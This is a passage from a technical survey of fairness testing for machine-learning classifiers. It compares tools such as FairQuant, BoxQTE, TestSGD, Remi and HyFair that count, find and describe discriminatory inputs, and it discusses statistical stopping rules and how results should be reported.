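
The evaluation used Fairify's 25 networks and seven new ones for COMPAS, with a limit of 30 minutes. FairQuant never took more than about eight minutes. It found discriminatory inputs in all 32 networks, while Fairify found them in 20.

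| Network and protected attribute | Hidden neurons | FairQuant's time | Certified free of discrimination | Certified discriminatory | Undecided | Certified free by Fairify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age (BM-4) | 300 | 71 s | 87.0% | 0% | 13.0% | 3.7% |
| German Credit, age (GC-3) | 9 | 7 s | 58.4% | 0% | 41.6% | 3.0% |
| German Credit, age (GC-5) | 124 | 1 s | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
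| Census Income, gender (AC-5) | 128 | 4 min | 19.1% | 0% | 80.9% | 0% |
| COMPAS, race (compas-7) | 10,000 | 101 s | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

FairQuant certifies more than Fairify, but its bounds can be too wide to be of much use. For the census network in the table, the discrimination rate could be anything from just above zero to 80.9%. Network size is not the only obstacle, since 42% of the domain remained undecided for a German Credit network with only nine hidden neurons. Kim and colleagues put that domain at over 435 trillion individuals.

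By contrast, FairQuant calculated exact rates for the COMPAS networks, even with 10,000 neurons. But in all seven networks, each discriminatory pair accounts for 0.16% of the domain, which implies that the domain had only 625 combinations of non-protected values. If so, a loop making 1,250 predictions, two per combination, would have given the same rates.

A bound can also make random sampling more efficient. All the discriminatory inputs for the second German Credit network in the table are in the undecided 0.19% of its domain, so a draw from that part would be about 500 times as likely to reveal discrimination as a draw from the whole domain.

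Before FairQuant, *DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calculated a lower bound on the share of a domain that is free of discrimination. The tool joins the network to a copy of itself so that both share the non-protected inputs, passes the result to a solver for neural networks, and halves any region where the solver finds a discriminatory input. Splitting on a randomly chosen attribute worked about as well as more elaborate rules. In half an hour, it certified an average of about half the domain as free of discrimination for COMPAS networks with five layers of 10 to 50 neurons. The solver slowed down quickly as networks grew. For models trained on biased data, answering a question about women under 25 took an average of 2 seconds on networks with four layers of 10 neurons and 226 seconds on networks with four layers of 30.

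### Cutting a tree ensemble into boxes

Discriminatory inputs are easier to count exactly for a tree ensemble because its output changes only at a finite number of thresholds. Zhao and colleagues use this property in BoxQTE, the tool that produced the exact discrimination rates quoted in the section on random sampling.

Each path from the root of a tree to a leaf sets a range for some attributes, such as an income below 300 and an age of at least 50. Combining the conditions of one path from every tree gives a box. All inputs in a box reach the same leaves, so the ensemble gives them the same output. The boxes don't overlap, and together they cover the input domain.

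An input is discriminatory if changing only its protected attributes can move it into a box with a different decision. Under the strict definition, when two boxes have different decisions, the discriminatory inputs in the first box are those whose non-protected attributes all fall within the second box's ranges too. Checking every such pair of boxes therefore finds every discriminatory region.

1. The solver finds a box.
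2. It looks for another box with the opposite decision that inputs in the first can reach by changing protected attributes.
3. BoxQTE adds the affected part of the first box to its total, taking care not to count any part twice, and the solver looks for the next partner.
4. When the solver proves that no partners remain, the box is finished. The others go through the same steps, several at a time, with the largest first.

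A tester can stop at any point and still have valid bounds. Let N be the size of the domain, F the combined size of the finished boxes, and D the size of the discriminatory part of those boxes. Then

D/N ≤ discrimination rate ≤ (D + N − F)/N.

The lower bound is calculated as if the unfinished boxes contained no discrimination, and the upper bound as if they were entirely discriminatory. Starting with the largest boxes narrows the gap sooner. In one test, the bounds were 1.4 percentage points apart after 250 seconds with this ordering and 60.5 points apart without it.

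### A three-tree example

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the boxes with three trees that assess loan applicants by income (0 to 1,000), race (codes 0 to 4) and age (0 to 100).

- The first tree adds −0.17 for races 0 and 1 with an income below 300, 0.85 for the same races with a higher income, and −0.02 for races 2 to 4.
- The second separates incomes below 600 from the rest. Below 600, it adds 0.70 for races 0 to 2 and 1.62 for races 3 and 4. At 600 or more, it adds −0.19 for ages below 50 and 1.75 for the others.
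- The third adds 0.72 for ages below 50 and −1.30 for the others.

The ensemble approves an applicant when the sum is above 0. The trees have three, four and two paths, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. Twelve are impossible, for instance because they require an income both below 300 and above 600, so 12 boxes remain. The table shows the sum for every kind of applicant. Some boxes take up more than one cell.

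| Income | Age | Races 0 and 1 | Race 2 | Races 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 300 | Below 50 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 2.32 |
| Below 300 | 50 or over | −0.77 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 300 to below 600 | Below 50 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 2.32 |
| 300 to below 600 | 50 or over | 0.25 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 600 or more | Below 50 | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 600 or more | 50 or over | 1.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

With race as the protected attribute, an applicant is discriminatory if the signs in their row differ. That happens in two rows, which together cover everyone aged 50 or over with an income below 600. Two boxes lead to refusal, and three pairs account for all the discrimination:

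- races 0 and 1 with an income below 300, against races 3 and 4
- race 2, against races 0 and 1 with an income from 300 to below 600
- race 2, against races 3 and 4 at any income below 600.

Incomes below 600 make up 60% of the income range, and 51 of the 101 ages are 50 or over, so the discrimination rate is 0.6 × 51/101 = 30.3%. Processing the boxes from largest to smallest would tighten the bounds as follows.

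| Boxes finished | Share of domain finished | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (races 3 and 4, income below 600, age 50 or over) | 12.1% | 12.1% | 100% |
| 4 | 48.0% | 12.1% | 64.1% |
| 6 | 64.0% | 12.1% | 48.1% |
| 9 | 82.2% | 30.3% | 48.1% |
| 12 | 100% | 30.3% | 30.3% |

After nine boxes, the tool has found all the discrimination but must still prove that the last three boxes contain none. A generator could also have found every discriminatory region by then, but it could not prove that there were no others.

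Zhao and colleagues tested BoxQTE on gradient-boosted ensembles of 50 trees with a maximum depth of 3, trained on the five usual datasets. It calculated the exact rate in all 25 settings within a ten-minute limit, taking 131 seconds on average. For comparison, they adapted the region-splitting method from DeepGemini and FairQuant to trees. Its best variant finished in 9 of the 25 settings.

All nine were among the ten settings that used the strict definition, and in three of them region splitting was faster. BoxQTE's main advantage came in the other 15 settings, which allowed some non-protected attributes to differ by up to a tenth of their range.

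### What the generators missed

To compare BoxQTE with generators, Zhao and colleagues drew a million inputs from the discriminatory regions of each model and removed duplicates. Four generators each ran for an hour on the same models. Three of the ten models had no discriminatory inputs, and the table shows the other seven.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Discrimination rate | BoxQTE, distinct inputs | AFT | ExpGA | Themis | SG |
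|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, age | 0.36% | 1,000,000 | 94,328 | 6,801 | 91 | 309 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 8.17% | 1,000,000 | 155,892 | 6,942 | 2,257 | 1,744 |
| COMPAS, age or race | 2.85% | 31,658 | 15,754 | 105 | 1,140 | 98 |
| COMPAS, gender | 1.46% | 8,118 | 3,793 | 319 | 1,678 | 113 |
| German Credit, age | 0.04% | 999,987 | 66 | 1,930 | 12 | 29 |
| German Credit, gender | 2.19% | 999,997 | 142,362 | 45,311 | 2,455 | 649 |
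| LSAC, age or race | 0.09% | 999,999 | 0 | 18,481 | 75 | 0 |

Two rows have uncertain labels because the paper calls the protected attribute race in one table and age in another. The running times match, so both tables probably describe the same models.

The first COMPAS row gives the clearest measure of recall, the share of all discriminatory inputs that a generator finds. If the million draws were uniform, the list is almost certainly complete, because the chance of missing any particular one of the 31,658 inputs is about 1 in 50 trillion. Uneven draws could have left some out, which would make the true recall lower. AFT found at most about 50% of the discriminatory inputs, Themis 3.6%, and ExpGA and SG 0.3% each. ExpGA found less than a tenth as many as random sampling did.

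For the larger domains, BoxQTE's total depends mostly on how many draws Zhao and colleagues requested. They report that BoxQTE found 12.2 times as many discriminatory inputs as AFT on average, but ten million draws would have given a much higher multiple. Recall is probably far lower in these domains than on COMPAS. If the German Credit domain contains about 3.5 million inputs that are discriminatory with respect to age, as estimated earlier, the best generator found roughly one in 1,800 of them.

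The LSAC model on which AFT and SG found nothing is the most worrying case for a tester who only wants to know whether a model discriminates at all. A tester might well choose AFT because it found the most discriminatory inputs on five of the seven models, but would then have reported no discrimination on this one, where random sampling found 75 such inputs. Themis and ExpGA found at least some discriminatory inputs on all seven models.

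### How much of the gap is computing speed

BoxQTE has two advantages in this comparison. It uses the trees directly, while the four generators use only the model's outputs, and it ran up to 17 tasks in parallel. Parallelism doesn't explain the result on COMPAS, where BoxQTE took 36 seconds, which is about ten minutes of processor time even if all 17 tasks ran throughout. On LSAC, the same calculation gives up to 65 minutes, so the advantage in total computation there may be small.

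The generators' own code was probably a larger handicap. The paper does not report how many inputs Themis tried, but Themis samples uniformly, so dividing its total by the discrimination rate gives a rough estimate. The estimate is only 25,000 to 30,000 inputs an hour for the Census Income and Bank Marketing models and the German Credit model with age protected. For the two models with gender protected, it is about 112,000 to 115,000, or just over 60 predictions a second at two queries per input. An ensemble of 50 shallow trees can make predictions far faster when a program sends inputs in batches. The low totals for Themis therefore reflect its implementation more than random sampling itself.

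The COMPAS domain is also small enough to check completely. Dividing the 31,658 discriminatory inputs by the discrimination rate of 2.85% gives a total of about 1.1 million inputs, far fewer than in the version of COMPAS counted earlier. At 1,000 predictions a second, a simple loop would check them all in 19 minutes and find every discriminatory input, which none of the four generators did in an hour.

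The same division gives only 0.56 million inputs for the COMPAS row with gender protected, although both rows should have the same domain. This may be because the list for gender contains only one member of each pair. If so, and if AFT's total included both members, AFT's apparent recall of 47% in that row could be twice the true value.

These problems weaken the comparison of speeds more than the finding that generators miss a lot, since an hour is a normal time limit in this literature and testers use the programs as they are. For a tester who has access to the trees and whose ensemble is about as large as those in the table, counting is the better choice, because BoxQTE gave an exact rate in under four minutes on every model there.

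### Larger ensembles

The models in these tests were small. A tree of depth 3 has up to eight leaves, so 50 such trees allow up to 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, combinations of paths. Most of these combinations have conflicting conditions, so no input can follow them. Even so, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble and that the running time depends on the number of pairs. Their results don't show whether BoxQTE could handle an ensemble of several hundred deeper trees.

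Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) approximate the count to handle larger models in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*. Their tool, XCount, treats each combination of protected values and its possible counterparts as a separate problem, then samples from the results to estimate their combined size without counting overlaps twice. The user chooses the allowed error and the confidence. In the experiments, the estimate had to be within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%.

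XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths from 3 to 6. The best general-purpose counting program solved 721. About half of the problems were too hard to solve in that time, even approximately.

XCount counts each region between neighbouring thresholds once, whatever its size. The three-tree example has three income ranges, three race groups and two age groups, so it has 18 regions. Six of them (33%) are discriminatory, compared with 30.3% of inputs. The two figures are close here, but a model with many narrow regions could have a high share of discriminatory regions and a low discrimination rate.

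The tests also did not apply the strict definition. Naik and colleagues usually chose eight attributes at random to treat as protected, allowed a change across only one threshold, and for most datasets required the raw score to change by more than 2. In the three-tree example, changing race never moves the raw score by more than 1.07, so XCount would report no sensitive regions if it required a change of more than 2, even though 30.3% of the inputs are discriminatory.

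### What a complete count leaves out

An exact rate, like an estimate from uniform sampling, gives every combination of attributes the same weight, so the three-tree lender's 30.3% would mean little if all its applicants were under 50. Kim and colleagues say that FairQuant could use a realistic population instead of a uniform one, but the tester would have to supply that population. A tester can also use BoxQTE's list of regions to find which real records fall inside a discriminatory region.

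The count, though exact, also depends on how the tester defines a pair. BoxQTE can allow a tolerance on the non-protected attributes and ignore predictions below a chosen confidence. Zhao and colleagues' version of the three-tree example allows income and age to differ by up to 5 and considers only applicants whose prediction has a confidence above 80%. This excludes everyone counted in the 30.3%, because their predictions have a confidence of at most 68%. The violations it counts are instead among approved applicants aged 45 to 49, who are included because someone of another race and up to five years older would be refused.

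A model with a rate of exactly zero may still discriminate. BoxQTE proved in under a tenth of a second that the census model has no discriminatory inputs with respect to gender or race. The proof was most likely this fast because the trees never use those attributes, in which case the model could still discriminate through proxies.

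## Finding the subgroups behind individual failures

A complete count measures how common discrimination is, and a generator supplies examples, but neither identifies the people affected. ADF generated 47,644 discriminatory inputs for one census model. A developer cannot tell from these rows of numbers which applicants need further review, or whether the rows come from one flaw or many.

For the linear lender from the first section, a single description can replace the whole list of discriminatory applicants. Every applicant on it has an income that exceeds twice their debt by more than $25,000 and at most $30,000, and the lender always refuses the version with s = 0. The developer can then look for that condition and see which group is disadvantaged.

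Tallying the failures by sex does not show which sex the model disadvantages. When the attribute has two values, every discriminatory pair contains one man and one woman, so a complete list of failures is always half women. The tester has to record which member of each pair gets the worse decision and then find out what the pairs have in common.

### How many subgroups there are

Checking one protected attribute at a time can miss the affected people. Suppose a lender approves all white women and Black men but refuses all white men and Black women, and the four groups are equally large. The approval rate is then 50% for each sex and each race. Kearns, Neel and colleagues called this problem fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

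One remedy is to check every combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. If k attributes have v₁, …, v<sub>k</sub> values, there are v₁ × … × v<sub>k</sub> full combinations. Including subgroups that leave some attributes open, such as "women over 60 of any race", raises the total to (v₁ + 1) × … × (v<sub>k</sub> + 1) − 1. The table applies these formulas to two-valued attributes and the 45,222 records of Census Income.

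| Two-valued attributes | Full combinations | All subgroups | Average records per full combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 26 | 5,653 |
| 5 | 32 | 242 | 1,413 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,048 | 44 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 14,348,906 | 1.4 |

If a model approves 30% of the people in a subgroup of 44, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 14 percentage points. In a subgroup of 1,413, it is about 2 points. Real subgroups differ in size, so many are much smaller than the average.

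### TestSGD: searching for subgroups with unequal outcomes

*TESTSGD* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) presents a tool that searches for subgroups defined by short, readable rules. The tool needs only the model's predictions and the training data.

1. List the possible rules for each protected attribute. A rule on race can name any set of races except all of them, and a rule on age can cover any run of neighbouring ten-year bands.
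2. Combine the rules, using at most one per attribute, and discard any combination that fewer than 5% of the training records satisfy.
3. Draw real records from inside and outside the subgroup. Change one non-protected attribute of each by a small step, such as one unit, and query the model on the results.
4. Calculate the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Stop when its margin of error is at most 5 percentage points.
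5. Rank the subgroups by their gaps.

With sex, five races and ten age bands, the first two steps allow 3 × 31 × 55 − 1 = 5,114 subgroups before the 5% threshold removes any. On Census Income, TestSGD tested 880 subgroups in about 14 minutes. On a US communities dataset with ten numerical protected attributes, it tested 13,282 in about eight hours.

The margin of error for a gap is the sum of the margins for the two rates. In the paper's example, the model predicted a high income for 283 of 1,000 inputs representing white men aged 40 to 59 and for 91 of 1,000 representing everyone else. The margins are 2.8 and 1.8 points, so the gap is 19.2 points, give or take 4.6. Each rate's margin has a confidence of 95%, and Zhang and Wang multiply these to get 90.25% for the gap. This figure is cautious, because two independent errors rarely reach their limits in opposite directions at once. The usual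 formula for a difference gives a confidence of about 99% for the same margin.

The independence assumption is harder to defend. The German Credit data in these tests had 600 records, so a subgroup at the 5% threshold would contain 30 people. Drawing 1,000 inputs from them mostly produces slightly altered copies of the same 30 records. At a favourable rate of 70%, the formula gives a margin of 2.8 points for 1,000 independent people but 16 points for 30. The reported margin therefore describes the model's behaviour around those records better than its treatment of the wider population. The margin also applies to one subgroup at a time, and picking the largest of several hundred estimated gaps tends to select gaps inflated by chance.

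The table shows the subgroup with the largest gap for five of the neural networks.

| Dataset | Subgroup | Prediction | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | White or Asian-Pacific men aged 40–79 | High income | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| COMPAS | Men of 40 or over, Hispanic or "other" race | High risk of reoffending | 20.7% | 83.1% |
| Law School | Asian or Black men | Passes the bar | 84.5% | 99.5% |
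| Bank Marketing | Clients aged 10–89 | Takes a deposit | 3.3% | 41.5% |
| US communities | At least 40% of women divorced, at most 80% of residents white | High violent crime | 83.8% | 23.2% |

A large gap does not show that the group was disadvantaged. Zhang and Wang describe the COMPAS result as discrimination against older Hispanic men, but a low risk score is the better outcome for a defendant. The Bank Marketing result compares nearly everyone with clients aged 90 or over, because the 5% threshold applies to the subgroup but not to the people outside it.

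The size threshold can also determine whether there is a finding. For the Law School network, the largest gap was 16.3 points with a 1% threshold, 15.0 with 5%, and only 1.0 with 10%. A tester using the 10% threshold would have missed the effect on Black men. Zhang and Wang suggest that lawmakers should probably choose the threshold.

As with other group measures, these gaps can appear even in a model with no discriminatory inputs. To connect the two kinds of evidence, a tester can check each member of the subgroups with the largest gaps against their counterparts.

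Zhang and Wang also retrained each network on extra examples from its worst subgroup. For COMPAS, the gap fell from 62.4 points to 4.2 with almost no loss of accuracy. But it fell because the retrained network treated the better-off group worse, which can't be seen from the gap alone. The share of the older Hispanic and "other" men labelled high risk rose from 20.7% to 80.9%, while the rate for everyone else barely moved.

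### Why checking every subgroup is hard

A program can list every subgroup when there are only three protected attributes, but it needs a faster method when there are many attributes or when subgroups are defined by weighted sums of attributes. Kearns and colleagues showed that a faster method that always works would also solve a well-known hard problem in machine learning.

They weight a subgroup's gap by its size, so that a slightly unfair rule affecting millions can count for more than a very unfair one affecting ten people. Let g be 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else, and let D be 1 when the model approves. The violation is

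P(g = 1) × |P(D = 1 | g = 1) − P(D = 1)|.

Suppose the model approves half of all applicants, and someone tries to predict its decisions from membership alone, guessing "approve" for members and "refuse" for the rest. The guess is right with probability

½ + 2 × P(g = 1) × (P(D = 1 | g = 1) − ½).

Suppose a model approves half the population overall, but 80% of a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population. Guessing that the model approves everyone in the subgroup and rejects everyone else is right 56% of the time. For a subgroup with a low approval rate, the opposite guess works. Finding a subgroup with unequal outcomes is therefore equivalent to finding a rule that predicts the model's decisions better than a coin toss.

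The general form of this prediction task is weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that beats guessing whenever the chosen class contains a good one, without assuming anything about how the data arose. No known efficient algorithm does this for every dataset, even for some simple classes of rules. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* concludes that auditing is computationally hard in almost every case if it must work on the worst possible data.

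Real data are rarely that bad, and ordinary learning algorithms often find good rules. A tester can train a regression or a small tree to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the regression or tree predicts better than guessing, its rule describes a subgroup worth checking. If not, the tester cannot tell whether no such subgroup exists or the algorithm failed to find it.

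Kearns and colleagues also used such an auditor during training. They set up a game in which the auditor repeatedly finds the most unfairly treated subgroup and a learner adjusts the classifier. The game provably reaches the best classifier that meets the subgroup constraints, as long as the learning algorithms solve their part of the problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common fairness methods often satisfied the limits for sex and race separately but violated them for combinations of the two.

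Zhang and Wang ran this method on their networks, using subgroups defined by weighted sums. It found smaller gaps than TestSGD did, 13.9 points against 20.2 on Census Income and 22.4 against 62.4 on COMPAS. Part of the difference may come from weighting by size, which favours large groups with moderate gaps. A weighted sum of sex, race and age is also much harder to explain to a developer than "men over 40".

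### Remi: learning where decisions flip

TestSGD describes people by their protected attributes. A developer who wants to fix a model also needs to know the circumstances in which those attributes affect its predictions, such as an income range or a type of job. Remi, a tool Akash and colleagues introduced in 2026, learns these circumstances from pairs.

It labels each person "fair" if the person and their counterpart get the same decision, and "unfair" otherwise. It then trains a decision tree to predict this label and reads each path to an "unfair" leaf as a rule. AFT's trees instead predict the model's decisions.

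Their main example is the hiring program mentioned earlier, where ethnicity affects the decision only through college rank. The program hires anyone with a rank of at most 5, and anyone whose rank is less than their years of experience plus 5. A low rank is good, and belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to it. So an applicant with 12 years of experience gets a different decision depending on ethnicity if their rank before any addition is at least 12 and below 17.

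Of the 30,000 simulated applicants, 2,250 revealed discrimination, and Remi produced 97 rules that covered 98% of these cases. The best rule covered 301 of the 2,250 (13%), with ranks from 14.6 to 17.25 and 12 to 14.8 years of experience. The rules averaged about 12 conditions each.

The tree needs so many rules because the affected region is a diagonal strip, where rank exceeds experience by 0 to 5. Each split tests only one attribute, so the tree has to fill the strip with small boxes. If the tester added a column for rank minus experience, two splits would describe nearly all of it. A long list of rules can therefore mean that the tree lacks a useful attribute, not that the model has many separate flaws.

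Akash and colleagues found something similar in two other hiring programs. Using only the original applicant's data, the tree's best rule covered 89% of the failures. With the counterpart's changed values added, a single rule with three conditions covered all of them. For a reoffending program, a simpler rule, age up to 20 and at most three earlier offences, covered all 206 failures.

The rules can also act as a guardrail that sends anyone who matches a rule to a human reviewer instead of deciding the case automatically. In the hiring example this reduced the failures from 2,250 to 2. But it also flagged 2,670 applicants whose decision did not depend on ethnicity, so more than half of the referrals were unnecessary. Akash and colleagues attribute such errors to fair and unfair cases that lie close together. On a scoring program with random elements, 1,338 of 3,286 failures remained.

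### Rules for neural networks

Akash and colleagues then applied Remi to 12 neural networks trained on Census Income, using discriminatory inputs from ExpGA. Remi produced roughly 440 to 470 rules per network, covering between 41% and 84% of the failures. Hardly any developer would read that many rules, but in seven of the 12 networks, a single rule with two to five conditions covered at least half of the failures. In the best case, a rule with five conditions covered 70%.

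However, these percentages cover only the inputs that ExpGA found. A genetic search produces many offspring from its fittest rows, so a rule that covers 70% of its output may only reflect where the search concentrated. A tester can check this by sampling inputs uniformly, or from real records, and measuring what share of the failures among them the same rule covers.

On the first census network, the guardrail left about 4,100 to 4,300 discriminatory inputs whichever generator supplied the failures. The starting totals were 7,173 with Themis, 26,647 with ExpGA and 38,049 with LIMI, so the reported reduction ranged from 43% to 88%, depending largely on how many failures the generator had found to begin with. Retraining on the failures from Themis raised the total from 7,173 to 7,571.

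### HyFair: ranking failures by severity

Remi gives every failure the same weight, so its best rules describe the most common failures, which may not be the most serious. HyFair, the tool from *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, measures severity by how many clearly different scores a person would receive across all combinations of protected attributes. It divides the model's 0-to-1 output range into bands 0.05 wide and counts the bands that contain at least one of those scores, so the count, k, can be at most 20. DICE counts groups of outputs in much the same way.

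HyFair combines a solver with a random search.

1. Encode two copies of the network for a solver that handles linear constraints and whole-number choices, and look for a pair of counterparts whose scores differ by more than 0.05. If the solver proves that none exists, stop.
2. Score the input with every combination of protected attributes and count the bands.
3. If this does not improve on the best count so far, ask the solver for a new pair, which helps the search leave a region where nothing changes.
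4. Usually keep that input as the next candidate, but sometimes try a random record instead. Accept a worse candidate with probability e<sup>−d/T</sup>, where d is the drop in k and T is a setting called the temperature.

The last step is simulated annealing, which accepts some worse candidates to help the search avoid stopping at the first local peak. A drop from 12 bands to 10 has a 61% chance of being accepted at a temperature of 4, but only a 2% chance at 0.5.

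Four-hour runs on AC2, a census network, found an average of 2,245 inputs with scores that differed by more than the tolerance. An average of only 3.8 of them, or about one in 590, reached the maximum difference of 19 bands, and the first of these took an average of 80 minutes to find. A developer who reviewed 100 of the 2,245 inputs at random would have about a 16% chance of seeing at least one that reached the maximum. The average difference on this network was still large, at 14 bands. The worst cases were more common on another census network, where 170 of 1,846 inputs reached the maximum.

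HyFair's solver was also more productive than Fairify's on most of the 20 networks. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* reports that Fairify's solver tends to return counterexamples close to each other, while HyFair's returns them from different regions.

HyFair's certificates may be unreliable, though. HyFair reported that two bank networks were free of such differences, but on one of them, BM7, Fairify found an average of 8.4 counterexamples per run, with scores in about five bands. Scores in five bands cannot all lie within 0.05 of each other, so at least one of the two results must be wrong.

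Like DICE's measure, k counts scores rather than decisions, so it can be low even in a serious case. If half of an applicant's counterparts score 0.1 and half score 0.9, k is only 2, but half of them are denied the loan. Because k measures how arbitrary the scores are, a tester interested in harm should also record how many counterparts get the worse decision.

### When fewer failures hide worse ones

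Severity matters most when a developer compares a model before and after a repair. The HyFair study retrained its networks on the inputs HyFair had found. On one bank network, BM5, the number of failures fell from 1,608 to 264, but the largest k rose from 6 to 9. On AC2, the number of failures fell from 2,245 to 1,244 and the average k from 14.0 to 4.8, but the largest k rose from 19 to 20. Reporting only the number of failures, or even the average severity, would have made both repairs look like clear improvements.

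HyFair also describes the conditions around its worst cases. It generates 5,000 neighbours of a severe input, labels the most severe 5% and trains a decision tree to separate them from the rest. One rule for AC2 covers people who work 39 to 64 hours a week, are not married to a civilian spouse and have modest capital gains, and it also limits job type and country. To test the rules, the tool breaks their conditions and measures k again. On AC2, average k fell from 11.7 to 2.5. Using such rules as guardrails on the original network reduced the number of failures to 955 but lowered the largest k only slightly, to about 18.

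### Estimating the worst case with extreme value theory

The largest difference a tester finds depends on how many people they examine. In *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025) estimate how large it would become with more people. They subtract each person's score from the score the model gives that person's counterpart in the other group. A result of 0.25 means the person would have scored 25 percentage points higher in the other group.

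Averages of many independent measurements tend towards a bell curve, whatever the measurements are. Extreme value theory gives a similar result for their maximum, which under fairly mild conditions tends towards a generalized extreme value distribution:

P(maximum ≤ z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]<sup>−1/ξ</sup>).

μ sets the typical size of the maximum, σ its spread, and ξ the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, the differences have an upper limit of μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is near zero, the probability of large differences falls exponentially. If ξ is clearly positive, the tail is heavy and the method offers no guarantee about larger samples.

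Choosing where the tail begins is difficult. A low threshold includes people with ordinary differences, which are little help in estimating the extremes, while a high one leaves too few people to fit a curve. Monjezi and colleagues use the 50 largest differences in each group. If a statistical test suggests that these do not form a suitable tail, the program generates more people with a GAN or a similar model and tries again, for up to 20 minutes.

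For a census network with race as the protected attribute, the average difference was −0.04 for white people and 0.03 for Black people, which means that white people scored slightly higher because of their race and Black people slightly lower. The table shows the largest difference expected among a given number of people.

| People scored | White, original | Black, original | White, after repair | Black, after repair |
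|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Among 1,000 Black people, the worst-affected person would lose about 42 percentage points because of race, compared with 14 points among 1,000 white people. The two averages differ by only 7 points.

The repair used exponentiated gradient, a standard method for balancing error rates between groups. It reduced the average difference in error rates, the usual measure, from 0.05 to 0.02, but made the worst cases far larger for both groups. The paper's own summary measure doesn't show this increase because it subtracts one group's μ from the other's. Its size fell from 0.13 to 0.07 because white people's worst case grew more than Black people's. A tester should therefore report each group's tail as well as the gap between them.

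Monjezi and colleagues examined 40 combinations of model, dataset and protected attribute, and found a tail gap above 0.05 in 19 of them and an average gap above 0.05 in 10. Four common repair methods preserved or improved average fairness in 63% of cases but widened the tail gap in 35%. Choosing a model's training settings to directly reduce the tail gap narrowed it in 18 of 20 cases.

They also report that the fitted curves support extrapolation in 76 of 80 cases (95%), mostly because the estimated shape is negative, which implies an upper limit. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1 anyway. For Black people in the original census network, the fitted limit is 0.28 + 0.08/0.08 = 1.28, which is higher than any possible difference. The 76 cases also include fits with shapes of −141 and −347, on small datasets where even the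 largest differences were close to zero.

The estimates also assume that future applicants resemble the sampled ones and that changing only the protected attribute gives a valid comparison. Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that the true worst case is unknown, so the largest difference in held-out data is only a lower bound. The record of the person with that difference is still useful because it gives a developer an actual case to examine, while the fitted curve estimates how severe the worst case may be without identifying the person affected.

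## Deciding when to stop and what to report

A fitted worst case, a subgroup's failure rate and a count of discriminatory inputs all depend on how long the tester searched. Testers of ordinary software face the same problem. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, noted that people who run automated tests were asking what assurance a run without bugs gives them and when they can safely stop. A fairness tester can stop at a time limit, at a target number of failures, at a statistical bound, or when a score suggests that the tests have exercised the model thoroughly.

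### Time limits and target counts

A time limit is the easiest rule to apply, and published comparisons often use an hour. It keeps the running time predictable, but the result depends partly on how fast the generator's code runs. A limit on queries is easier to reproduce. Stopping at either limit gives no information about the inputs that the run did not reach.

With a target count, the run ends once the search has found a set number of discriminatory inputs, say 1,000. The first one is enough to prove that the model discriminates. The tester chose the total, so it doesn't show how common discrimination is. All 1,000 inputs could also be near-copies of one failure. If the model rarely discriminates, the run may never end.

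The rule works better with independent random draws, because the number of draws needed to reach the target then gives an estimate of the discrimination rate. If the k-th hit comes on draw n, (k − 1)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate. A tester who needed 4,000 draws to collect 50 hits would estimate 49/3,999, or about 1.2%.

### Statistical bounds

A tester can also sample at random, as Themis does, until the confidence interval around the discrimination rate is narrow enough or, if no discriminatory inputs are found, until the 3/n upper bound on the rate falls below a chosen limit. This lets the tester draw conclusions about untested inputs.

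The tester has to fix the rule in advance, though. At a true rate of 1.2%, a batch of 100 draws has a 30% chance of containing no hits. Someone who keeps drawing batches and reports the first clean one has an 83% chance of getting it within five attempts.

A bound on the rate also doesn't show whether more testing would reveal a new kind of failure. *STADS* (2018) treats this as the problem ecologists have when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Its main tool is the Good–Turing estimate:

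chance that the next test reveals a new species ≈ species seen exactly once / tests so far.

In ordinary software, a species can be a path through the program. A fairness tester has to decide what counts as a kind of failure, such as a combination of job type and housing, and finer categories will give a higher estimate. The simple formula also assumes that every test comes from the same random process, so it applies to a random sample but not to a local search around failures already found.

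### Neuron coverage and surprise

Researchers have also borrowed adequacy metrics from neural network testing. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output passes a threshold for at least one test input. It is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out the implicit assumption that increasing neuron coverage improves a set of tests. Two variants are based on neuron outputs outside the range seen in training. Neuron boundary coverage includes outputs above or below that range, while strong neuron activation coverage includes only those above it.

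Surprise measures how unusual an input is by comparing the network's neuron outputs for that input with those recorded for the training data. The likelihood version estimates how rare such outputs are in training, and the distance version measures how far they are from the training outputs.

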